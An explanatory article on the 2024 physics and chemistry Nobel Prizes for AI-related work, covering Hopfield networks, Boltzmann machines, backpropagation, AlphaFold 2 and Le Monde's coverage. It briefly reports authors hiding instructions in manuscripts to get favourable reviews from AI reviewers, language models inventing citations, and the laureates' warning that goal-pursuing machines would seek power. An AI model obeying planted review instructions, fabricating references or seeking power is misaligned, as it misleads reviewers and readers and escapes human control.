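# David Larousserie of Le Monde on AI in scientific research: AlphaFold, mathematics and the 2024 Nobel Prizes

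## The 2024 Nobel Prizes and Le Monde's coverage of AI in science

David Larousserie is a science journalist at the French daily *Le Monde*. Science journalists now write a lot about artificial intelligence (AI), partly because scientists use it in their research. On two consecutive days in October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry that recognised work involving AI. The physics prize went to two researchers whose ideas helped make the technology possible, and the chemistry laureates included two who had used it to predict the shapes of proteins. *Le Monde* has also reported on mathematicians who have begun to work with programs that find proofs.

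This account draws on scientific and institutional sources and on other writers' references to *Le Monde*, not on the newspaper's own articles. It therefore does not establish how Larousserie judges the prizes or the science behind them, or how much of the paper's reporting on AI is his. It also includes no biography of him. The strongest independent evidence of his work is a May 2026 article on fraud in scientific publishing.

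### The two prizes

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the physics prize first, on 8 October 2024. In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), it named John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto as laureates "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". They shared 11 million Swedish kronor equally. Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns and can restore a damaged one. Hinton's Boltzmann machine, which grew out of Hopfield's network, learns how probable different patterns are in its data.

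The chemistry prize followed on 9 October. It was worth the same sum but was split less evenly. The Academy announced in *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024) that half would go to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". The other half went jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, "for protein structure prediction", so each received 2.75 million kronor, a quarter of the prize. Their system, AlphaFold 2, dates from 2020.

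Baker's half of the chemistry prize can only loosely be called a prize for AI. The Academy singles out a protein he designed in 2003 that was unlike any then known. At the time, his program, Rosetta, looked for low-energy arrangements of atoms without using a neural network. Researchers began using AI for protein design later. In a French review article on the prize, Aguéro-Pizzolo, Bettler and Gouet (2025) credit AI with several artificial proteins of medical interest.

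### Neural networks, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which is set by training the network on data. The brain inspired the original design, in which the units, or nodes, represent neurons and the connections represent synapses. The resemblance is loose, and each unit only does arithmetic.

In *Intelligence Artificielle*, a set of lecture slides, the French computer scientist Schiex draws one artificial neuron that receives a shade of pink as three numbers: 1 for red, 0.6 for green and 0.6 for blue. The neuron multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and another number called the bias. An activation function turns the total into an output.

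Suppose that this neuron has to pick out reddish colours, and that its output is "yes" whenever the total is above zero. Suppose too that the weights start at arbitrary values, 0.2 for red, 0.5 for green and 0.3 for blue, with a bias of −1. For the pink, the total is

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 1 = −0.32,

so the output is "no", which is wrong. Training corrects the weights by a fixed rule. After a wrong "no", the rule adds half of each input to the matching weight, and 0.5 to the bias. After a wrong "yes", it subtracts the same amounts. (This is the rule of the perceptron, a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1957.) Two corrections, one on the pink and one on a pure green, are enough to get both colours right:

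| Stage | Weights (red, green, blue) | Bias | Total for pink | Total for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | −1 | −0.32 (wrong) | −0.5 (right) |
| After the correction on pink | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.04 (right) | 0.3 (wrong) |
| After the correction on green | 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 | −1 | 0.24 (right) | −0.7 (right) |

Nobody wrote a definition of "reddish" into the program. Any definition it has is in four numbers, which came from the examples. But the trained neuron rejects pure red, the reddest colour there is, because inputs of 1, 0 and 0 now give a total of −0.3. Two examples don't constrain the weights enough to rule out this mistake, so training would need more colours.

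Networks in practical use differ from this mainly in scale. They have many neurons, usually in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs, and millions of weights or far more. Training calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would reduce the error. A reader can follow the whole calculation with four numbers and see why pure red fails, but when there are millions, the calculation is no longer a usable explanation, even though each step is still plain arithmetic.

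A network can be trained without anyone supplying the right answers. In its physics announcement, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of training that strengthens the connection between two nodes when both have high values. If the nodes are the pixels of an image, pixels that are bright together end up strongly connected, and the weights of those connections retain a trace of the image. Hopfield's network stores its patterns in roughly this way.

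### What a protein is

A protein is a long chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. There are generally 20 kinds of amino acids, and a chain can contain from a few tens to several thousand of them. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Some proteins drive the chemical reactions of living cells. Others work as hormones or antibodies, or form the material of tissues.

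Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene. Measuring the protein's shape is much harder and can take years of laboratory work for a difficult protein. Researchers therefore wanted to compute the shape from the sequence alone, which is called protein structure prediction. They had been trying since the 1970s but had little success until AlphaFold 2, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

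Baker works on the reverse problem, protein design, which starts from a useful shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. A chain of only 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and nobody could make and test more than a vanishing fraction of them. Designers therefore depend on computers to predict which sequences are worth testing, so the two halves of the chemistry prize are more closely related than their separate citations suggest.

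### Honouring a method and honouring a result

The physics prize went to methods that underlie AI. Hopfield and Hinton built learning machines from ideas that physicists had developed to describe matter, rather than using their networks to discover something new about magnets or atoms. The chemistry citation for Hassabis and Jumper, by contrast, mentions neither AI nor neural networks. It recognises an answer to a question that chemists had been asking for half a century, and the same wording could have been used if someone had found the answer with a better theory of folding and no machine learning.

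The two prizes therefore need different kinds of evidence. A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure by measuring the protein. The physics citation depends on the word "enable", which is a claim about influence. Testing that claim means asking how much of present-day machine learning descends from two networks of the 1980s, and what would have happened without them. Historians can argue about that, but no measurement will settle it. AlphaFold 2 doesn't prove the claim, even though it is a neural network and its developers won a Nobel Prize the day after the physics award. It is neither a Hopfield network nor a Boltzmann machine, and the line of descent from them is long and has many other contributors.

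Physicists who welcomed the award gave two different arguments for it. Ellen Moons, who chaired the Nobel Committee for Physics, said neural networks are now useful in physics, for example in developing new materials with specific properties. Michael Moloney, chief executive of the American Institute of Physics, emphasized what physics had contributed to computing. In the congratulations that AIP (2024) published on the day of the award, he spoke of "how elements of physics have driven the development of computational algorithms" that mimic biological learning. Moloney's argument is more relevant to a physics prize, because Moons's would apply just as well to any instrument that physicists find useful, including an ordinary computer. Neither was a neutral judge, since Moons spoke for the committee and an institute of physics has every reason to be pleased when physics gets credit for AI.

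The Nobel organisation said in its short popular summary, which Brown University (2024) reproduced, that machines can now mimic memory and learning but that "computers cannot think". Many philosophers and computer scientists would dispute that, but the prize does not depend on it, because a network can restore a damaged image whether or not the process counts as thought.

The early claims for the chemistry prize were mostly about scale. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reported that AlphaFold 2 could predict the structures of virtually all the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified, and that more than two million people in 190 countries had used it. Aguéro-Pizzolo and colleagues call the event a revolution in structural biology and point to the same library of nearly 200 million structures. These impressive figures show that biologists badly wanted predictions and now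 have them in bulk, but the number of users is little evidence of how often the predictions are right.

### Le Monde's coverage, as others record it

*Le Monde* was covering AI in research before the 2024 Nobel Prizes. On 17 January 2024 its science pages carried an article on the rise of AI in mathematics, which IRIF (2024), a computer science institute in Paris, highlighted on its website the next day. The link in IRIF's notice gives the headline as "Une intelligence artificielle fait ses preuves en maths", a pun on *faire ses preuves* (to prove one's worth) and *preuves* (proofs). The AI in the headline is very probably AlphaGeometry, a program that solves olympiad geometry problems, which Google DeepMind published the same day as the article.

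IRIF took notice of the article because it quotes Vincent Jugé, a lecturer at Gustave Eiffel University on secondment to the institute. The institute introduced the article by asking whether AIs will soon surpass their masters, and promised readers only the beginning of an answer. Its notice does not name the journalist, so either Larousserie or a colleague may have written the article.

On 12 October 2024, three days after the chemistry prize was announced, *Le Monde*'s economics pages published a piece by J. Barral under a headline to the effect that AI will speed up scientific research far more than anyone can imagine. Polytechnique Insights' *How AI is emerging as a teammate for mathematicians*, an interview with the mathematician Amaury Hayat, cites the piece in its introduction for the idea that researchers can use models on a large scale to explore avenues that are hard to reach with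 traditional approaches. The introduction attributes this idea to *Le Monde* as a whole, a common shorthand that is risky here because newspapers publish people who disagree with one another. Barral's forecast is weak evidence of how the science desk weighed the Nobel Prizes and no evidence of what Larousserie thought.

The coverage on record from 2026 is gloomier. *Les publications scientifiques à l'heure de l'IA*, an interview about academic publishing by Larrouqué (2026), opens with a *Le Monde* report of 13 May 2026. According to that report, the rate of erroneous citations in medical publications had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, affecting at least 3,000 articles, some of which inform treatment decisions. Larrouqué takes the rise as a sign that researchers use AI widely, and suspects that references invented by one model are fed into others. The timing is consistent with AI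 use, since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and language models are known to invent references. But a count of erroneous citations cannot by itself distinguish references invented by AI from those invented by people.

Larousserie's article had appeared a week earlier, on 6 May. According to its headline, fraud in scientific publishing is becoming commonplace, and people are buying contributions to embellish their CVs. David Rochefort, the specialist in academic journals whom Larrouqué interviewed, cites the article while describing paper mills, businesses that sell researchers a place on an article's list of authors or use AI to write the whole text for them. He adds that Larousserie's article draws on several studies. The citation shows that Larousserie covers research integrity, but not whether he puts any of the blame on AI.

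Rochefort's explanation emphasizes money more than technology. The number of scientific publications in two large databases grew by nearly 50 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the number of researchers available to review them grew much more slowly. Publishers that charge authors per article also earn more by accepting more. Nearly all of this growth came before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have caused it.

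Rochefort also describes how AI can make matters worse. Someone with access to an open database of health records can have a model write article after article from whatever correlations the database contains. Reviewers who are short of time hand manuscripts to a model, and some authors have responded by hiding instructions in their text that ask the model for a favourable review. A wrong protein structure will eventually be tested against measurements, but a dull, plausible paper built on a chance correlation may never interest anyone enough to be checked. AI now does some of the checking too. Rochefort cites Scancar and colleagues, who screened the literature with machine learning and estimated that about 10 per cent of published cancer research articles come from paper mills.

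## How the physics prize work functions, and whether it is physics

### Storing and restoring a pattern

Hopfield's network is simple enough to run by hand. Every unit has the value +1 or −1 and a connection to every other unit, though none to itself. To store a pattern, multiply the values that it gives to each pair of units and use the product as their weight. Two units with the same value in the pattern get a weight of +1, and two with opposite values get −1. (Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used the values 0 and 1, but the algebra is simpler with +1 and −1.)

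Take four units and the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight between units 1 and 2 is +1, as is the weight between units 3 and 4, and the other four weights are −1. Now damage the pattern by reversing the second unit, which gives (1, −1, −1, −1), and let the units update one at a time. To update a unit, multiply the value of each other unit by the connecting weight and add up the results. If this input is positive, the unit takes the value +1, and if it is negative, −1. The second unit receives

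(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = +3,

so it flips, and the network has restored the pattern. The inputs to the other three units are +1, −1 and −1, which match the values they already have, so none of them would have changed even if it had gone first.

Hopfield showed why this process has to stop. He gave each state of the network a number, its energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their values. The sum counts every pair twice, so it is halved. This energy is unrelated to the electricity the computer uses. In the damaged state three pairs fit their weights and three don't, so the energy is 0. In the restored state all six fit and the energy is −6. When a unit changes, the energy falls by the change in the unit's value times its input. The second unit went up by 2 with an input of 3, so the energy fell by 6. Since a unit only moves in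 the direction of its input, no update can raise the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually reach one where no single flip would lower the energy.

The guarantee holds only if each weight is the same in both directions and the units update one at a time. In the state (1, −1, 1, −1), every unit has an input opposite to its own value. If all four update at once, they flip back and forth forever. If they update one at a time, the network settles into either the stored pattern or its mirror image, (−1, −1, 1, 1), depending on which unit updates first. The mirror image also has an energy of −6, because the weights record only which units agree.

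### What the network owes to magnets

Physicists already had this formula. In the simplest model of a magnet, the Ising model, each atom is a tiny magnet, or spin, that points up or down. In a ferromagnet such as iron, neighbouring spins lower their energy by pointing the same way, so at low temperatures most of them line up. Such a magnet can store one bit, up or down, as the physicist Marc Mézard points out in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024). A network with a single stored pattern is equivalent to a ferromagnet, because every weight becomes +1 if we redefine "up" for each unit as its value in the pattern.

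To store more, Hopfield needed something like a spin glass, a disordered magnet in which some pairs of spins favour pointing the same way and others favour opposite directions. No arrangement suits every pair, and the spins can settle into many low-energy states. Hopfield knew this physics well, partly from long contact with Philip Anderson, who shared the 1977 physics prize for work on magnetic and disordered systems. ENS's *Prix Nobel de physique 2024*, by the physicists Simona Cocco and Rémi Monasson, highlights those exchanges. Physicists usually start with the interactions and look for the low-energy states. Hopfield's new step was to start with the states he wanted, the memories, and ask which interactions would produce them. The physicist Haim Sompolinsky describes this reversal in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024).

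When a network stores several patterns, each weight is the sum of the weights for the individual patterns, so the patterns interfere with one another. In a network of N units that stores K random patterns, the pattern being recalled pushes each unit towards the right value with a strength of about N. The other patterns together push it in a random direction with a typical strength of √((K − 1)N). For 100 units and 10 patterns, the two strengths are about 100 and 30, so errors are rare.

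Hopfield tried this on a computer. With 30 units, 5 patterns and random starting states, about 85 per cent of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10 per cent in stable states "of no obvious meaning". With 100 units, 5 patterns were almost always preserved exactly, but with 15 patterns, only about half were preserved with fewer than five errors. He put the storage limit at roughly 0.15 patterns per unit.

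Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later used spin-glass theory to show that very large networks can store at most about 0.138 random patterns per unit. (The close agreement is partly luck, since Hopfield's units of 0 and 1 store fewer patterns at a given accuracy.) At that limit the push towards the right value is still 2.7 times the typical interference, and only about four units in a thousand would go wrong at the first update. But each of them then passes a wrong value to all the others, and above the limit the errors multiply until almost nothing is left of any stored pattern, old or new. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, calls this a genuine phase transition, an abrupt collective change of the same kind as a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature.

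### The Boltzmann machine

A Hopfield network stops in the nearest energy valley. That suits a memory, but a network searching for the best interpretation of an image must be able to climb out of a poor valley. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) therefore makes the updates random. A unit with a strongly positive input usually takes the value +1, but sometimes it takes −1, which raises the energy. A number T, analogous to temperature, controls how often this happens. After running for long enough, the network visits a state of energy E with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), a formula from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann.

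The four-unit network has only 16 states, so its probabilities are easy to work out:

| States | Number | Energy | Share of time at T = 1 | Share of time at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stored pattern and its mirror image | 2 | −6 | 98.9% | 22.0% |
| One flip away from either | 8 | 0 | 1.0% | 48.3% |
| Two flips away from both | 6 | +2 | 0.1% | 29.7% |

At T = 1 the network still behaves much like Hopfield's. At T = 10 each of the two lowest states is more likely than any other single state, but there are seven times as many other states. Ackley and his co-authors recommended starting at a high temperature and cooling slowly, as metalworkers do when annealing, so that the network finds a broadly good region before it settles.

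So far somebody has chosen the weights, but a Boltzmann machine learns them from examples. Training aims to make the network, when it runs freely, produce each pattern as often as it occurs in the data. Visible units hold the data, and the network also needs hidden units because a weight can only relate two units. For example, the data might consist of three units, each on or off, with an even number always on (000, 011, 101 or 110, all equally often). Each unit is on half the time and each pair is on together a quarter of the time, as if three tossed coins had produced the data, so the pairs don't reveal the rule. Hidden units that connect to all three can represent it.

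Training compares two conditions. In one, the data fix the visible units and only the hidden ones update. In the other, the whole network runs freely. In both, the program measures how often each pair of units is on together, and then changes each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (pᵢⱼ with data − pᵢⱼ running freely),

where ε is a small number. If two units are on together 40 per cent of the time with the data and 25 per cent without, the weight between them goes up. Once the two figures match for every pair, the weights stop changing. Ackley and colleagues found it surprising that the rule needs information only from the two units a weight connects, even though it improves the fit of the whole network.

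Training was slow because the network has to settle into a statistical balance in both conditions before every small change to the weights. The inventors themselves called the algorithm very slow, and for years hardly anyone had a practical use for it.

### Backpropagation and what the prize credited

Almost all of today's networks learn by another method, backpropagation. It suits feedforward networks, whose layers pass signals only from input to output. Backpropagation starts from the error in the output and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to that error.

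In the smallest example, one input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds one output. If the input is 1 and the two weights are 2 and 0.5, the hidden unit has the value 2 and the output is 1. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 1, and it changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 2) = −2 as the output rises. Multiplying this rate by the hidden value of 2 gives the rate for the second weight, −4. Carrying the −2 back through the second weight, 0.5, and multiplying by the input gives the rate for the first weight, −1. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, but raising the second reduces it four times as fast. Raising each weight by a tenth of the size of its rate gives weights of 2.1 and 0.9, an output of 1.89 and an error of about 0.01. A large language model repeats this arithmetic for many more weights, sometimes a trillion or more.

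Hinton's primer *Boltzmann Machines* explains that the Boltzmann rule doesn't require passing errors back through the network, as backpropagation does. The two methods came together because of a practical difficulty with backpropagation. In networks of about five layers or more, some of the rates it calculates become so small that training takes impractically long. Hinton turned to the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has connections only between visible and hidden units, and for which he published a much faster approximate training method in 2002. In 2006 he and his colleagues trained a deep network one layer at a time as a series of these machines, then adjusted the whole network by backpropagation.

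The method worked and brought researchers back to a neglected field, but within a few years faster graphics processors allowed them to train deep networks without the preliminary step. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton called the restricted machines "historical enzymes". The comparison is apt, since an enzyme speeds up a reaction and is not part of the product. Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, told Physics Today that it was arguable whether deep learning would have arrived anyway, but that it would not have happened in the same way.

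The prize citation is broad enough to cover nearly anything the two men did with neural networks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) is more specific, crediting them with the Hopfield network, the Boltzmann machine and Hinton's later work on deep networks. It also covers backpropagation, but says that David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams "reinvented" the scheme in 1986, and credits them with showing that a network with a hidden layer could learn tasks that are impossible without one. The Academy's account for the general public, *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), leaves out backpropagation altogether. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was therefore wrong, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, to read the citation as a prize for inventing backpropagation. Still, it is awkward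 that the winners of a prize for enabling machine learning did not originate the algorithm on which the field now most depends.

### Is it physics?

Some professional physicists said on social media that the prize-winning work was not physics. After the chemistry prize, people joked that ChatGPT would be next for the literature prize. The serious objection is that physics studies the natural world, whereas artificial neural networks are made by people. Today's networks do not have much to do with the brain either, where backpropagation is "a totally unrealistic mechanism", according to the physicist Sara Solla. Hinton is also not a physicist. He gave up the subject after his first year at university because, he said, he could not do the complicated mathematics (Berloff and Laussy, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*). Marcus has no doubt that Hinton made major contributions to machine learning,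 but cannot see how they advanced physics.

Defenders of the prize usually reply that physics is a way of working and can take anything as its subject, as Hopfield has said for years. Bialek, a colleague of his at Princeton, adds that the borders of physics have moved before, since physicists once dismissed the study of solids as "squalid state physics" and cosmology used to belong to religion. Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 prize for work that included the theory of spin glasses, also welcomed the wider definition. The history is right, but the definition is too broad, because almost any quantitative science would count as physics if someone with a physicist's habits of mind took it up.

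A better defence is that physicists gained from the work. Hopfield's model gave them a new kind of spin glass, one with designed states, and they found a phase transition in it and calculated where it occurs. This would count as physics even if the network had never been useful. The work also led to a theory of learning that still produces results. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes, AI, and the convergence of knowledge fields* traces the first observation of "double descent" to the physics literature. In double descent, a network's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the network grows. The paper presents the physicists' theory as a competitor to the one computer scientists more commonly use.

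Hinton's half of the prize is harder to defend in this way. The Boltzmann machine uses an old formula from physics to solve a problem in learning, and the advance was in the learning. Physicists have since studied such machines closely, and similar models describe the joint activity of real neurons surprisingly well. But by Bialek's account, the researchers who developed that approach attached little importance to the connection. Half the prize therefore seems to be for physics, and the other half for computer science that owes a great deal to physics.

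Some defenders have blurred this distinction. *The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2025), the European Physical Society's editorial in Europhysics News, says that the Hopfield network "describes a material's characteristics due to its atomic spin". That is true of the mathematics, which Hopfield used to store patterns, but not of the network itself.

The Academy gives impressive examples of how neural networks have been useful to physicists. They helped find the Higgs boson at CERN in 2012, make an image of the Milky Way from neutrinos detected at the South Pole, and sharpen climate models without extra computing power. But the Academy does not trace any of these results to a Hopfield network or a Boltzmann machine.

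### Who did it first

The most bitter complaints have been about credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who co-invented a widely used network for speech and language, called the prize "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a reply to *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford, 2025), a mailing-list notice for a discussion of the award. He has a stake, since some of the early work he says Hinton neglected is his own, but many of his dates are easy to check.

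Schmidhuber's case against Hopfield is that the Japanese researcher Shun-ichi Amari published essentially the same network in 1972. Amari's network stored patterns in weights made from their correlations and recalled them from similar patterns. Hopfield's 1982 paper cites later work by Amari but not the 1972 paper, and Hopfield's 2007 survey omits it too. As Schmidhuber concedes, Hopfield added an analysis of storage capacity and an energy function for units that update one at a time, whereas Amari's all updated at once. Schmidhuber says this difference hardly matters in practice. It matters a great deal to the theory, because the energy argument fails when units update together, as the four-unit example shows, and the energy function is what attracted the spin-glass physicists.

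Hopfield did not claim the storage rule as his own either, and cited earlier papers for it. Amari deserves more than the brief citation the committee gave him. But a missing reference is not evidence of copying, and even Schmidhuber allows that the plagiarism may have been unintentional. Amari responded generously, saying that physics had widened from the laws of matter to include the laws of information.

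Schmidhuber cites Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa against Hinton because they trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965. Their work refutes the claim that nobody could train hidden layers before the 1980s, which the Boltzmann machine's inventors helped to spread. It doesn't show that anyone had anticipated the Boltzmann machine, because Ivakhnenko and Lapa's method fits each layer to known right answers, while the Boltzmann machine learns the probabilities of patterns without being given right answers.

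There is little dispute left over who deserves credit for backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa published the method in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 thesis and later applied it to neural networks. Fortune (2024) reported complaints that the prize had overlooked Werbos as well as Amari. But the committee cites both Linnainmaa and Werbos, and Hinton had already accepted that he did not invent the method, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn't Invent Backpropagation*.

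Schmidhuber's claim that Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines are irrelevant to modern AI is more damaging than his plagiarism charge, and the prize's defenders partly agree with it. Bialek writes that large language models are "very far" from both, and that ChatGPT might have been developed without either, although they were part of the history that led to it.

He also mentions a possible link between Hopfield's network and language models. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield changed the energy function so that a close match to one pattern lowers the energy much more steeply, which lets a network store far more patterns than it has units. In 2020 other researchers connected this type of memory with attention, the step by which a language model picks out the relevant parts of a long text. But the design that made attention central to language models had been published three years earlier,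 so the mathematical likeness can't show that language models descend from Hopfield's network. Hinton's 2006 work is better evidence for the word "enable" in the citation, because it got deep learning going, although it was then no longer needed.

### The laureates' warnings

Both laureates have warned about the technology's risks, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about them. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) reported that he told reporters on the day of the award that "we have no experience of what it's like to have things smarter than us". The two men have argued that a machine able to break a goal into smaller goals would soon find that gaining power helps with almost all of them. Bernhard Mehlig, a physicist at the University of Gothenburg who teaches their work, thinks that talk of computers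 taking over makes people take less seriously dangers that already exist, such as fake images and computer-written texts meant to sway elections.

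## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and what it leaves unexplained

AlphaFold 2 learned by backpropagation, an established method. Its advances were the design of the network and how well it predicted a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

### Why nobody can try every shape

The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that the sequence should fully determine the shape. In principle, a computer could try every shape a chain can take and keep the one with the lowest energy, but there are far too many to try. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its results, cites Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a typical protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. A computer checking a billion billion shapes a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶.

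Real proteins fold by themselves, some within milliseconds, so they can't be going through every shape either. The forces between their atoms guide the chain toward lower energy, much as a Hopfield network reaches a stored pattern without visiting most of its states. Researchers have tried to simulate those forces, but even a moderately large protein takes too much computing, and the models of the forces are not accurate enough. AlphaFold 2 instead gets most of its information from evolutionary data.

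### Clues from related proteins

Related proteins in different species usually have the same shape, even after mutations have changed most of their amino acids. Suppose that two amino acids touch in the folded protein, and that one is lysine (K), which has a positive charge, and the other glutamate (E), which has a negative one. They attract each other. If a mutation turns the K into an E, the two repel and the protein becomes less stable, but a second mutation that turns the other E into a K restores the attraction. Natural selection favours the combinations that work, so the two positions tend to change together:

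| Species | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K | E | L |
| B | K | E | V |
| C | E | K | L |
| D | E | K | V |

Positions 12 and 47 always have opposite charges, which suggests that they touch, although they are 35 places apart in the chain. Position 80 varies independently. (With only four species, the match could easily be an accident of descent, so the method needs many more.)

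If position 12 touches 47 and 47 touches 63, 12 and 63 may also vary together without touching. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers got much better at separating direct from indirect links from about 2010, when they began to fit all the pairs at once. The statistical model they used is in effect a Boltzmann machine without hidden units, in which each unit can be any of the 20 amino acids instead of on or off. AlphaFold 2 doesn't contain that model and instead learns from examples how to read the related sequences.

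### Inside the network

The program first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up under the target, with one row per sequence and one column per position. It also adds a few measured structures of related proteins when they are available. The network then works on two tables, as *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes. The first holds the aligned sequences. The second has an entry for every pair of amino acids, so a chain of 100 needs 10,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers about how the two amino acids relate in space.

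The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, refines both tables together. In each block, the network combines the features of every two positions within each sequence and adds up the results over all the sequences, so the pair table reflects which positions change together. The pair table in turn influences which parts of the sequences the network attends to next.

The distances between amino acids also have to be consistent with one another. If one amino acid is 4 ångströms from a second, and the second is 5 from a third, the first and third must be between 1 and 9 ångströms apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The designers left the network to learn this rule, but made that easier by having it update each side of the triangle formed by three amino acids from the other two sides.

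The next part, the structure module, places the atoms. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. The module moves and turns them using the pair table, then sets the angles of their side chains. It doesn't keep neighbours in the chain joined, so it can correct one region without moving the others. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs impossible bonds, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

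The network then feeds its output back in as input, making four passes in all. To follow its progress, Jumper and his co-authors trained extra modules to draw a structure after every block, 192 structures per protein. For a protein called LmrP, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the COVID-19 virus, the network kept rearranging the pieces almost until the end.

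AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The network learns to predict its own errors during training, when the correct structure is available. On 10,795 chains newer than its training data, the scores had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy. Biologists can therefore use the scores to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on, though a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy.

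### What public data contributed

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 measured structures in 2020. Lupas and his colleagues estimated the public investment in such data at many billions of dollars. Training took comparatively little computing, about 11 days on 128 processor cores. The developers also had a first version of the network predict about 350,000 structures, and used the most confident predictions to train the final version. These predictions added training examples but still depended on measured data, because the first version had learned from it.

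The sequences were public as well. When Jumper and colleagues removed either of two large collections rich in sequences from soil, seawater and other environments, the average score fell by less than one point out of 100. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because the scores for a few proteins fell by more than 20 points each.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that neural networks still predict RNA structures no better than older methods. They think the main reason is that so few RNA structures have been available for training. RNA is also chemically different from proteins, so the shortage of data may not fully explain why neural networks do worse with it. But the comparison supports Rothman (2023), who stressed in *Starting at Go* that Hassabis and Jumper had built on decades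 of laboratory work.

### The 2020 test

In the early 1990s, some researchers reported success in predicting structures they already knew. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis therefore founded CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994. Every two years, laboratories hold back structures they have just measured or are about to measure, while other groups predict them from the sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing who made which prediction.

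The main score is GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. GDT is the average of the four shares. If they are 60, 80, 90 and 98 per cent, the score is

(60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

A score of about 20 means the prediction is largely random, and a score of about 50 means the overall shape is right. Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment, but Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020, put the threshold at 95. AlphaFold 2's median score that year was 92.4 overall and 87.0 for the hardest proteins. Even with a score of 92.4, up to 30 per cent of the amino acids can be more than 1 Å out of place.

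AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than its rivals. On the hardest proteins, it usually scored above 80 and the next-best predictions below 60. Its median error for the chain's backbone was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next-best method. In the organisers' overall ranking, *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* lists 244.0 points for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, Baker's group.

One assessor, Nick Grishin, said that the unknown group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's laboratory could check for cheating with a membrane protein whose structure nobody knew, and so nobody could have copied. For almost ten years the laboratory had been unable to work out the structure from its X-ray data, because such data lack information that only a good model of the protein could supply. AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough to supply it, and the laboratory readily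 solved the structure.

### The database and its users

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) published AlphaFold 2 predictions for nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in those proteins. In 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded their free database to about 200 million predictions. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) put its total users at 4.5 million in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*. By September 2026 it had more than 260 million predictions, according to Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*.

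Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that 631 of 20,504 human entries, about 3 per cent, conflicted with the current public record of protein sequences. The curators have since updated the database.

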